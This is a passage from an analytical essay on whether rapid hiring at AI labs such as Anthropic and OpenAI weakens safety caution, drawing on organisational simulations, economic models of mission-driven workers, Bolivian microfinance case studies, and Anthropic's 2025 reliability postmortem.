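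With slow socialisation (*p*₁ = 0.1), the same recruit needs about eleven rounds to reach a 3% chance of outscoring the code, but then stays above 3% for more than thirty rounds. Rapid turnover would remove many such people before they knew enough to contribute. This fits March's finding that turnover made the code worse when socialisation was slow. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of his simulation, also found that low turnover helped and eased the problem of strong socialisation.

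Turnover matters more when the world is changing. March gave each right answer a 2% chance of flipping in every round. Without turnover, the code improved at first, then declined until it was no better than chance, because people who all agreed had nothing left to learn from one another. When each person had a 10% chance per round of being replaced, the code remained moderately accurate. Facts about AI change quickly, so a lab whose staff agree and rarely leave may face the same problem, although it can also learn by testing its models. March's organisations could learn only from their members.

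The model's assumptions also favour dissenters. Its code responds only to people who really are better informed, which assumes that every organisation can accurately tell who was right. On questions that a lab can't test, such as whether a careful company should build frontier AI, leaders may treat agreement with them as a sign of good judgement, in which case the code doesn't improve.

### Teams that keep some distance

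In March's model, people influence one another only through the code. *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006) removes the code and has people copy colleagues directly. It simulates 280 people, each with 100 beliefs and connections to six others in the same small group. In each round, each person looks at the contacts who are performing better than they are and, on each question, adopts the majority belief among those contacts with a fixed probability (0.3 in the main runs).

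The researchers then replaced some of the links within groups with random links across the whole organisation. More cross-group links always made the organisation learn faster, but long-run performance, averaged over 100 runs, was best when about 10% of the links crossed between groups. Performance fell as that share rose towards 100%, and was worst when the groups were almost cut off from one another.

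Small groups with few outside contacts settle on different answers, so the organisation keeps a wider range of ideas. A few contacts are enough for a good answer to spread. With too many, everyone copies whoever is ahead early, and better ideas disappear before anyone has developed them. The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), also found that a moderate number of cross-group links worked best, and that this held for problems of different complexity, in changing environments and with staff turnover.

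This suggests that where a lab places outsiders matters. If it hires ten security engineers and puts one in each of ten research teams, each will spend most of the day with people who share the lab's assumptions. If it puts them in their own team, with regular contact with other teams, they can develop their ideas before having to defend them to everyone. The 10% figure describes an artificial network, so it isn't a guide to arranging teams in a real lab. Semi-isolation also protects any belief that a team shares. A sales team that mostly talks to itself could keep seeing safety reviews as a nuisance, just as a security team could keep its good habits.

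### How a culture survives rapid growth

March treated disagreement with the code as a possible source of knowledge, but managers who want to preserve a culture tend to see it as a problem. The sociologists J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll also treated it as a problem in their 1991 simulation of how organisations pass on their culture as people come and go. They argued that a culture can survive rapid growth if the organisation selects and socialises its recruits strongly enough.

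In an article for Stanford's business school about the researchers' later work on mergers, LaPlante (2006) explains the main parts of the model. Hiring selectivity is how carefully managers choose people who fit the culture. Socialisation can come from colleagues, who press one another to adapt, or from management, through training, retreats and bonuses. Alienation is the extent to which people who don't fit in choose to leave, perhaps because colleagues ignore them or managers give them unpleasant work. Selectivity, socialisation by management, and alienation had the strongest effects on whether two merged cultures became one.

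A simpler calculation than theirs shows why growth doesn't have to destroy a culture. Give each employee a score from 0 to 100 for agreement with the founders. Let *g* be the average recruit's distance from 100, let *r* be the number of recruits each year per existing employee, and let *s* be the share of everyone's distance from 100 that a year of socialisation removes. If *G* is the average distance across the whole staff, then a year later it will be:

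(1 − *s*)(*G* + *rg*) / (1 + *r*)

If this continues, *G* settles at (1 − *s*)*rg* / (*r* + *s*). For a company that doubles every year (*r* = 1), the average scores settle as follows.

| | Weak socialisation (*s* = 0.1) | Strong socialisation (*s* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits average 40 on arrival | 51 | 85 |
| Recruits average 80 on arrival | 84 | 95 |

A company that hires carelessly but socialises its recruits well ends up with almost the same score as one that hires carefully but socialises them badly. Faster growth makes little difference. If the first company tripled every year instead of doubling, its average would settle at about 82 instead of 85. However fast it grew, its average could never settle below 76, the score of a typical recruit after one year there.

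This assumes that someone keeps teaching the founders' views. If newcomers learn from their colleagues instead, everyone moves towards the current average. This makes people more alike but doesn't change the average, which falls as each year's recruits join. In a company that starts at 90 and doubles each year with recruits at 40, the average falls to 65 after one year, 52.5 after two and about 46 after three. This may be one reason why socialisation by management had such a large effect in Harrison and Carroll's model. At a lab where most people have arrived within the year, a recruit's colleagues may know little more about the founders' outlook than she does.

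Strong socialisation also protects whatever the leaders currently believe, whether or not they favour caution. If a chief executive becomes more willing to take risks and explains why in a persuasive essay, the practices that kept the staff cautious will spread his new view just as efficiently. A lab could therefore lose its caution without hiring any outsiders.

Harrison and Carroll's results come from a model too. Carroll told LaPlante that managers should treat the finding about alienation with caution, because it rests on specific assumptions. Mergers also bring in a whole workforce with its own culture, while ordinary recruits usually arrive separately. Hiring hundreds of engineers from the same few technology companies might resemble a merger more than a lab's managers realise.

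### The same practices limit dilution and dissent

Anthropic appears to use several of the practices that preserve a culture in these models. It screens candidates with a culture interview and spreads Amodei's views through his essays and staff meetings. Mills notes that its careers page uses the word "mission" six times. If these practices work, they should keep many newcomers from weakening the lab's caution.

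They should also reduce the number of newcomers who can tell the lab it is wrong. March warned that turnover would produce much less exploration if recruits already resembled the code, but he did not report simulating this. In the culture calculation, 1 − *s* is the share of a recruit's difference from the founders that survives her first year. People who fear dilution want that share close to zero, while people who hope for dissent want it close to one, so no value of *s* will satisfy both.

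This is an inference from models, and nobody has estimated *p*₁ or *s* at any lab. Anthropic's meetings reportedly include discussion, which could help leaders learn from staff as well as staff from leaders. An essay can also make a reader disagree about a subject they would never otherwise have thought about. The practices may have little effect on what anyone believes.

Labs also grow by adding people, while March's organisation replaces them. Suppose five well-informed newcomers disagree with the code on some question and four well-informed veterans agree with it. Then *k* is 1, and with *p*₂ at 0.5 the code has a 50% chance of changing. If two of the veterans had left, *k* would be 3 and the chance would be 87.5%. A lab that grows without losing its early staff keeps the people most likely to defend its assumptions. But it may also bring in far more newcomers than March's moderate turnover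 would, and with ten dissenters instead of five the code would almost certainly change. The model doesn't show which effect is larger, and at Anthropic the founders can outvote everyone else anyway.

A lab could soften the trade-off by selecting recruits for shared purpose without requiring shared beliefs. It could insist that they be willing to give up revenue to prevent a catastrophe, but accept different views on how likely a catastrophe is and whether the lab should exist. In March's terms, *p*₁ would be high for some questions and low for others. Asking how a candidate would feel if the stock went to zero for safety reasons mostly tests purpose. Asking for their views on large-scale risks partly tests belief, and if the lab favoured candidates who sounded more worried, it would screen out the people most likely to correct the founders' estimate of the danger.

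Purpose and belief are hard to separate completely, though. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible may want to prevent one and still see no reason to delay a product. The compromise works better for someone who thinks the risk is 2% when the founders think it is 20%. She has reason to make sacrifices, and her lower estimate could still change a decision.

A similar compromise is to socialise people slowly. A new security engineer could spend her first three months writing down what seems wrong before anyone explains the reasons for the lab's practices. Most of her objections would probably be mistaken, like most of the random beliefs of March's recruits, but the lab would have a record of them from before she learned to stop objecting.

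### Do people's views change after they join?

The evidence from real labs is only anecdotal. Nobody appears to have asked technical recruits what they thought about AI risk before they joined a lab and asked again later. Some employees reportedly repeat Amodei's positions, but this doesn't show that they changed their minds. They may have agreed with him before they applied, or they may have learned that it is wise to say they agree.

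Vendrov partly moved away from his lab's views. His doubts about Anthropic's strategy, though not about the danger of AI, grew while he worked there. His story shows that people who lose arguments with colleagues may resign instead of agreeing, and a resignation removes the dissenting view from the lab just as a change of mind would.

Amodei's reported doubts about why newer employees join are weak evidence that interviews and socialisation aren't making everyone alike. A recruit who joined for the money can still accept every essay about catastrophic risk, so we can infer little from doubts about motives about what newcomers believe about AI or whether those beliefs last.

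If a survey found that employees became more worried about AI after joining a lab, that alone would not show that social pressure had changed their views. AI has advanced so quickly that many people outside the labs have probably become more worried too. Employees also see unreleased models, so some could change their minds because of evidence. A good comparison would be with people who turned down an offer from the same lab in the same year. If both groups' views changed equally, the lab probably had little to do with it. If only the employees' views changed, researchers would still have to find out whether the cause was evidence or social pressure.

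## Do hires with no prior concern about AI risk weaken caution?

Mills reported in August 2026 that Dario Amodei had doubts about why newer employees were joining Anthropic. Amodei may have been concerned that they were joining for the money, and if so, he had reason to be. When the company went public three months later, 96% of its staff held shares worth more than $1 million, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, a Romanian account of a CNN story.

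An employee might not defend caution because she is greedy, because she thinks the danger is exaggerated, or because she cares about something that a delay would hold up, such as a cure for cancer. The dilution claim covers all of these people, but some may be more likely than others to change what a lab does.

### What a shared mission is worth to an employer

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models why some employers look for people who believe in the work. An employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort *e*, which equals the chance of success and costs her *e*²/2. The employer can't see how hard she works, so he pays a bonus *b* only if the project succeeds. Success is worth *π* to him and, if she cares about the mission, *θ* to her on top of any pay.

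She does best by choosing *e* = *b* + *θ*, so caring about the mission raises her effort as much as a bonus of the same size would, at no cost to the employer. He therefore chooses the bonus that maximises (*π* − *b*)(*b* + *θ*), which is (*π* − *θ*)/2, or zero if she cares more than he does. With *π* at 0.5 and basic wages left out, the formulas give these results.

| Worker | *θ* | Bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain |
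|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the employer's mission | 0.3 | 0.10 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Prefers a related mission | 0.1 | 0.20 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Cares only about money | 0 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.06 |

If all three workers have equally good offers elsewhere, the employer must pay more to keep them. An outside offer worth 0.125 would raise everyone's effort to 0.5, but would require bonuses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The believer accepts less because the job gives her something rivals can't.

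Something like this may have happened when Meta tried to recruit Anthropic's staff with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars. According to Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles to questioning Anthropic's new hires*, Amodei reportedly refused to match the offers, and many employees stayed anyway. They may have stayed for the mission or because they expected their Anthropic shares to be worth more than Meta's offer.

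In Besley and Ghatak's model, a worker who cares only about money is expensive but harmless, because the employer pays her for success at the mission itself. A lab can't easily do that. It pays partly in shares, and the share price follows expected profits much more closely than catastrophes avoided, so someone who cares only about money will tend to favour whatever raises the price. This argument goes beyond the model, but it is the most plausible version of Amodei's worry.

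Besley and Ghatak also consider an employer who can adjust the mission to suit the staff. Suppose a lab's mission is a number from 0 (release nothing that might be dangerous) to 1 (release everything immediately), and the founders' ideal is 0.2 while their recruits' is 0.6. In Besley and Ghatak's simple example, the employer does best by promising a mission halfway between these, at 0.4, because the recruits will work harder for it and need smaller bonuses. The founders then act less cautiously even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

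Recruits who care only about money don't pull the mission away from the founder's ideal, because no choice of mission would make them work harder. On this account, a founder should worry less about them than about recruits with a different ideal, such as people who joined to cure diseases as fast as possible. Whether the mission ends up exactly halfway between the two ideals depends on the preferences assumed in the example, but some pull towards the recruits' ideal is plausible.

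Besley and Ghatak suggest that trustees and internal promotion can both protect a mission. Anthropic has trustees, but it hired an executive from Stripe to replace a co-founder as chief technology officer. Besley and Ghatak also warn that a mission is harder to change when people joined for it, which is a drawback if the mission is mistaken. They assume that money doesn't affect anyone's commitment, so their model can't predict how $20 billion would affect a founder's.

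### Two lenders in Bolivia

The nearest real comparison is Battilana and Dorado's (2010) study of two Bolivian lenders to the poor. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* describes how both had to serve a social purpose and support themselves commercially. Almost nobody had experience of doing both, so each lender had to choose among candidates who lacked that combination.

*In Search of the Hybrid Ideal* (Battilana, Lee and colleagues, 2012) describes how BancoSol, a bank formed in 1992 from a non-profit's lending operation, hired some people from social work and others from finance. Its first chief executive, Francisco Otero, planned on "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers". Despite the training, the two groups resented each other and fought so much that the bank could hardly operate.

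Caja Los Andes opened three years later and learned from BancoSol's troubles. It hired graduates with almost no work experience and trained them as loan officers who would care about both the social mission and running the business. To keep the social mission first, it based their pay on the quality of their loans as well as the number. This slowed growth at first, but Battilana and colleagues judge it the more sustainable of the two approaches, and BancoSol later moved towards it.

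Anthropic's executives from Stripe and Instagram arrived with long experience of commercial companies, like the bankers at Bolivia's BancoSol, but Anthropic screens and socialises recruits more as Los Andes did. The screening may not be enough if these hires are like BancoSol's employees, who found it hard to give up what their previous jobs had taught them.

BancoSol's problem was conflict, but people who fear dilution expect caution to weaken without much open disagreement. Battilana and colleagues think an organisation is more likely to drift from its mission when everyone comes from the same sector, because they slip back into familiar habits. By that reasoning, a lab whose safety researchers and salespeople argue constantly may be less likely to drift than one where the arguments have stopped because the salespeople are now the majority.

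Two cases can suggest how hiring affects a mission, but not how often it does so or by how much. Los Andes differed from BancoSol in whom it hired, how it trained them and when it started, and it also had BancoSol's mistakes to learn from, so nobody can say which difference mattered most.

*BancoSol: The Challenge of Growth for Microfinance Organizations* (1996) called the bank an outstanding success at reaching poor clients and sustaining itself, and found that it had more clients than any similar lender in Latin America. BancoSol had either resolved its internal conflicts within four years or done well despite them. Its performance had worsened by mid-2000, which *Banco Solidario S.A.: la estrategia de recuperación 2000–2004* (2005) attributes to both external and internal causes. By 2004, however, it was rated the best institution in Bolivia's financial system.

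Battilana and Dorado studied whether the lenders could pursue two aims at once, which is only part of what matters at an AI lab. Neither lender had to decide whether to stop lending because its loans might cause a catastrophe.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Altman returned, and three of the four directors left the board.

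Staff numbers don't support blaming newcomers for the letter, even though OpenAI had doubled in size that year. On Pasricha's figures, the company had 375 employees at the start of 2023. Even if everyone who refused to sign was one of those 375, about four-fifths of that group must have signed, or slightly fewer if some had already left. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too.

The letter wasn't clearly a rejection of caution either. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that it had not arisen from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to be able to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. The letter is better evidence that a united staff can defeat a board without having a vote on it. A board that wanted to stop a dangerous release might face the same revolt,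 and the outcome would depend on what most employees believed.

Much of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May, and OpenAI broke up their superintelligence team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety had left.

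Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Priorities and computing power were the leadership's responsibility, and he did not blame new colleagues. The disagreement also predated the arrival of most of OpenAI's commercial staff, since Anthropic's founders had left the company after disputes over safety in 2020.

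Departures can also make newcomers look responsible for a change that began before they arrived. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, and 60 of them fear an AI catastrophe. Its leaders decide to take more risks, 30 of the 60 resign in protest, and the lab hires 130 people who have never thought about the subject. The share of staff who fear a catastrophe has fallen from 60% to 15%, and the lab is less careful than before. An outside observer would probably blame the hiring, although the leaders' decision came first.

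### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company expects to have in place as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a rewrite of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

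By then at least 53% of Anthropic's employees had joined since the end of 2024. But the founders still led the company, and in 2024 they had appointed a co-founder, Jared Kaplan, as the officer responsible for the policy. No public evidence suggests that recruits asked for the change.

The founders could have reached this conclusion without recruits. They believe that AI will keep advancing whatever any one company does, and someone who believes that will see little point in a pause that lets a less careful rival take the lead. The change seems to come more from this founding assumption than from recruits weakening the company's caution. A newcomer who rejected the assumption would have been more likely to object than a loyal member of the founding cohort.

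It is also debatable whether the rewrite made Anthropic less cautious. If pausing alone would only hand the lead to a more reckless company, the old pledge might have made everyone less safe. But a company can nearly always say that a rival is close behind, and a pledge to pause would matter more in a closer race. Fore quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that a pause in AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but also that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be made safe.

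An earlier episode supports the same conclusion. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. In March 2024, the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its rivals' models. Some employees have since said that not advancing the frontier was a strategy and never a commitment. Either way, Anthropic gave it up a few months after its staff reached about 300, well before most of its current employees joined.

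Newcomers have not stopped Anthropic from being careful. Mills notes that it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber-attacks and cyber-defence, because of safety concerns. This was in 2026, during its fastest hiring. The founders presumably made the final decision, so this is weak evidence that the recruits themselves are cautious.

### What 1,100 signatures can show

More than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition to the US government. This counts against the idea that growth has made AI researchers indifferent to danger.

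But without knowing when the signatories joined their companies, we can't infer much from the total about whether newcomers care less. Most of the signatures could have come from the 940 people who worked at Anthropic at the end of 2024, or from the thousands who joined later. Even if every signatory worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about a fifth of its staff in September.

Even a count of new and old signatories could mislead. Suppose a lab has 900 early employees and 4,100 later ones, and 200 from each group sign. Then 22% of the early employees have signed, compared with only 5% of the later ones, though the equal counts make the two groups look equally worried.

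That gap wouldn't settle the matter either, because someone three months into a job may be more hesitant to sign a public letter than a colleague who has been there five years. It would be fairer to compare people who had been at their labs for the same length of time when similar letters came out in different years.

The letter also asked little of the signatories' own employers. It called for a government-led effort, so employees could sign it without wanting their own lab to fall behind. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. The dilution claim is about whether employees would support a delay by their own lab alone, even if it put the lab at a disadvantage, and a signature doesn't show that they would.

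Growth can increase the number of objectors while reducing their share. Suppose 240 of a lab's 300 employees would object to a reckless release, and the lab grows until 1,060 of 5,300 would. The share of objectors has fallen from 80% to 20%, but their number has more than quadrupled. Whether the lab is now easier to restrain depends on how objectors exert pressure. The OpenAI letter worked because nearly everyone signed it, and a fifth of the staff could not have had the same effect. But a lab would struggle to test a model if the 50 people who knew how to do it refused, however large its staff.

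### Competition, revenue and shares

While the labs were hiring, they also faced stronger competition, signed much larger contracts and made their employees rich. Any of these could have weakened their caution even if their staff had not changed.

American hospitals show how competition can change a mission-driven organisation. Besley and Ghatak cite research on managed care, in which health insurers control costs and make hospitals compete harder. As it spread, non-profit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance. That gives even a manager devoted to the patients a stronger reason to think about money. Anthropic's prospectus describes harsher competition. By thezvi's reading, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can help build their own successors.

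Revenue matters more once a company has large bills it can't avoid. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic has to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Revenue is growing fast enough that Anthropic may pay easily. But a long delay to a major model would now be dangerous for the company, and the founders know this at least as well as any salesperson does.

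Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 added to the pressure. Legal experts told NPR, for *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), that the demands of being a public company might impair decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Employees, though not mainly the newcomers, have a direct interest in the share price. Noahpinion's *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* quotes estimates of the stakes by Andrew Benson, whose company tracks shares in private firms. His estimates assume a valuation of $2 trillion, and at the lower offering price the stakes were worth between a quarter and a third less.

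| Joined | Employees | Estimated stake each |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2023 | 300–500 | $110–400 million |
| 2024 | 440–640 | $200–300 million |
| 2025 | about 1,360 | $70–95 million |
| 2026 | about 3,000 | $10–20 million |

By these estimates, people hired in 2026 make up 57% of the staff but hold 9–18% of the employees' stock. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, a typical 2026 hire would lose $1–2 million, someone who joined by 2023 would lose $11–40 million, and each of the seven founders would lose about $2.8 billion.

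People don't necessarily care more about larger losses. Someone with $300 million can lose a tenth of it and live as before, while a recruit may be counting on $1 million to buy a house in San Francisco. The founders have also promised to give away most of their wealth. That reduces their personal interest in the share price, but it doesn't remove the temptation to avoid delays, because a founder who plans to give $16 billion to good causes can reason that a delay would leave less money for the poor.

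Owning shares can also keep employees quiet, even those who were most cautious to begin with. Weinberg calculates that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million once the options vest. Benson told CNN, according to Antena 3, that people at Anthropic knew how much it would cost them to leave. It is harder to threaten to resign with $66 million at stake. Selling shares can have the opposite effect. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% on the first day of trading, and someone who has already banked several million dollars can afford to resign on principle.

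The policy rewrite came nine months before the flotation, so the flotation can't explain it. But Anthropic's staff had known for some time that their shares might make them rich. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes an earlier buyback, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, that let people with at least two years at the company each sell up to $2 million of stock. The early employees, who had been chosen most carefully for their commitment, benefited first.

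Employees' shares may eventually give them a say in how much power Anthropic's trustees keep. NPR reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders back them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". Early staff would dominate such an alliance, because employees' special votes depend mainly on how much they pledge to charity. If a recruit with $15 million and a veteran with $200 million each pledged half, the veteran would have about 13 times as many votes.

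Hiring is therefore the least convincing of these explanations for what the labs have done so far. Leaders made the decisions that critics regard as retreats, and they had reasons that would have applied with the original staff. The newcomers may still have weakened caution, because people who fear dilution expect them to do harm mainly by keeping quiet. If a manager suggests skipping a week of tests and nobody objects, there is no letter or resignation for a journalist to find.

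A lab could use its own records to check whether hires with no prior concern about AI risk weaken caution. Its teams face the same competitors and their members own shares in the same company, but some teams have many more recent hires than others. The lab could compare how often teams doing similar work asked for more time on safety grounds. It would also need to know what team members believed about AI risk when they joined.

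## Do engineers from mature industries bring reliability and security with them?

The claim that these engineers bring discipline is about working habits, such as refusing to release code that nobody else has read, rather than beliefs about AI. Hospitals and nuclear plants have improved by borrowing habits from other fields. But experienced people often do worse without their old colleagues and systems, and Anthropic had serious operational failures after it hired leaders from Stripe and Netflix. Even if these hires make a lab run very smoothly, it can still be doing something dangerous.

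### What the discipline consists of

Companies whose customers lose money when software fails have developed a fairly standard set of practices.

| Practice | What people do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Change control | A second person reviews each change, and the team keeps a record and a way to undo it | A small edit that breaks something elsewhere |
| Staged release | The team gives a new version to a few users first, known as the canary group, and watches for trouble | A fault that the tests missed |
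| On-call duty | A named engineer answers alarms at any hour and has the authority to act | A failure that everyone notices and nobody fixes |
| Least privilege | Each person and program gets only the access their work requires | A thief or careless employee who can reach everything |
| Incident review | After a failure, the team reconstructs what happened and changes the system instead of punishing someone | The same failure happening twice |

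Suppose an engineer at a lab changes the program that decides which server answers each request. A colleague approves the change, and 1% of users get it first. That night the error rate for those users doubles, an alarm wakes the engineer on call, and she undoes the change in four minutes. She doesn't open anyone's conversations with the model, because her job doesn't require that access. The next day the team finds that two kinds of server needed different settings, which the reviewer couldn't have known. They add an automatic check rather than blame him.

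Research groups often start without these practices because they don't need them. If an experiment crashes overnight, the researcher can restart it in the morning, and nobody else is affected. That approach becomes a problem when millions of people use the model or someone wants to steal it.

In Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week*, an infrastructure engineer called the operational foundation of AI companies "dangerously thin". The engineer was responding to a leak at Anthropic that began with a packaging error in a routine update, the kind of mistake that change control should catch. The article also cites attacks that week on two widely used pieces of software, Axios and LiteLLM. But companies in mature industries rely on shared software too, so those attacks don't show that AI labs are any worse.

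### Practices that travelled

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the American utilities that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and other veterans of the nuclear navy held many of its senior posts. Many utilities had been running reactors much as they ran coal-fired plants. The veterans brought strict procedures, continual training and a habit of studying small failures before they became large ones. The political scientist Joseph Rees tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

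INPO had no legal power over the plants, so it relied on embarrassment. It graded each plant and showed the grades to the assembled chief executives. They had good reason to press the weaker plants to improve, because a second accident anywhere could have shut down the whole industry. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The navy veterans don't deserve all the credit, because the government's regulator also tightened its rules and utilities spent heavily on equipment and training.

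Utilities had been hiring navy veterans long before the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators on duty there had served in the nuclear navy. They feared overfilling the system, a danger their training had stressed, so they cut back the emergency cooling water while the reactor was losing water. Hiring veterans one at a time had not changed how the utilities ran their plants. After 1979 the veterans had their own organisation, access to every plant and the attention of the people in charge.

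Practices can also spread between industries without anyone changing jobs. *Patient Handover from Surgery to Intensive Care* (Catchpole et al., 2007) describes how Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, learned from Ferrari's Formula 1 team and from airline captains. After a heart operation, staff have to move the child and a lot of equipment into intensive care and brief a new team. At the hospital, it was often unclear who was in charge of this, whereas in a pit stop one person watches the whole car and decides when it leaves.

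The new procedure put the anaesthetist in charge and gave each person a particular job. Staff had to connect the equipment first, then pass on the information, and then discuss the plan for the patient. Observers counted errors in 23 handovers before the change and 27 after it.

| Average per handover | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technical errors | 5.42 | 3.15 |
| Pieces of information left out | 2.09 | 1.07 |
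| Duration in minutes | 10.8 | 9.4 |

In a small before-and-after study at one hospital, technical errors fell by about 42% and omissions by almost half, and handovers didn't take any longer. The study counted errors rather than deaths or complications, and some of the improvement may have come from staff trying harder while observers watched. It is still fairly good evidence that a method can move between very different kinds of work, even though no mechanic joined the hospital. A lab might likewise gain some of the discipline by copying practices that other companies have described publicly, although someone inside the lab would need the authority to make colleagues follow them.

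### Skills that stay behind

Many heart surgeons work at more than one hospital. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano (2006) used this to study how surgeons' performance varied between hospitals, examining 38,577 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania. After adjusting for patients' condition, they found that a surgeon's patients at a hospital were less likely to die when he had recently done more operations there. More practice at other hospitals made no significant difference. Surgeons probably did better where they had operated more because they knew the nurses, anaesthetists and equipment there.

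An engineer who kept Stripe's payments running also depended on colleagues and tools. She may have had an alarm system there that thousands of people had improved over a decade, and a deputy who knew which alarms to ignore. At a lab, she'd have to build the alarm system before she could show her skill at using it.

In *Paying More to Get Less* (2011), Matthew Bidwell compared an investment bank's outside hires with people it promoted into similar jobs. The outside hires had more education and experience and earned around 18% more at first, but they got lower performance ratings for their first two years and were more likely to leave or lose their jobs. If senior engineers follow the same timetable, leaders who joined Anthropic in autumn 2025 would still be catching up at the end of 2026. But Bidwell compared outsiders with insiders who were ready for promotion, and a fast-growing lab may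 not have an insider who has run systems on the scale it now needs.

Experience can also harm performance. *Unpacking Prior Experience*, a 2009 paper by Gina Dokko, Steffanie Wilk and Nancy Rothbard, studied call-centre workers at an insurance company. Workers with more experience of related work had more relevant knowledge and skill, which made them better at the job. But among workers with equal knowledge and skill, those with more experience performed worse. The paper attributes this to habits and assumptions from previous employers. The harm was smaller for workers who adapted easily and for those who fitted the new company's culture.

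Dokko and colleagues found that experienced newcomers do their own jobs better when they fit in. This complicates the case for outsiders, because the claim that they bring dissent depends on their not quite fitting in. A lab may therefore need one person as its security engineer and another to question its strategy.

All three studies measured how well individuals did their own work. A chief technology officer's job is mostly to change how other people do theirs, so it resembles INPO's work more than a visiting surgeon's. The studies are therefore better evidence about individual engineers a lab hires than about executives who redesign its systems.

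### Whom Anthropic hired

Anthropic has recruited several leaders from large technology companies.

| Joined | Person | Previous employer | First job at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Jason Clinton | Google | Chief information security officer |
| May 2024 | Mike Krieger | Artifact (co-founder; earlier Instagram) | Chief product officer |
| September 2025 | Vitaly Gudanets | Netflix | Chief information security officer |
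| October 2025 | Rahul Patil | Stripe | Chief technology officer |

The dates for Krieger, Gudanets and Patil come from Observer. Clinton's comes from Databricks' speaker profile, *Jason Clinton*, which adds that he had spent more than a decade at Google, most recently defending the systems behind its Chrome browser against sophisticated attackers. Gudanets therefore took over from someone experienced in security, who became his deputy, as The Stack reported. Anthropic was also hiring specialists in incident response and cloud security at the time.

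Anthropic presented the appointment of Patil, an outsider, as a commitment to reliability and made him responsible for security and infrastructure, including the systems that customers use. McCandlish, the co-founder he replaced, stayed in charge of much of the system that makes the models. He kept control of pretraining, the first and largest stage, and took on the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results.

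### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's best-documented reliability failure came just before Patil arrived, when Claude gave some users worse answers than it should have for several weeks in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests to servers meant for much longer texts. At first, this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

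A faulty setting introduced on 25 August caused the second problem, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third shows why change control is hard. In December 2024, engineers found that Claude occasionally discarded the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025, thinking they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's chips, and that fault began to affect users.

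Anthropic already used several of the practices in the first table. Its engineers released changes to canary groups, undid the ones that failed and published a detailed technical postmortem. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that on 12 September the company promised the postmortem for the following week, and it published it on the 17th. The developer Willison (2025) called it a very bad month for Anthropic's reliability but was glad the company had explained the problems in such detail.

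The engineers' main difficulty was noticing that something had gone wrong. Unlike a payment, which either goes through or doesn't, a model's answer can be slightly worse than it should have been, and Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not captured the problems users were reporting.

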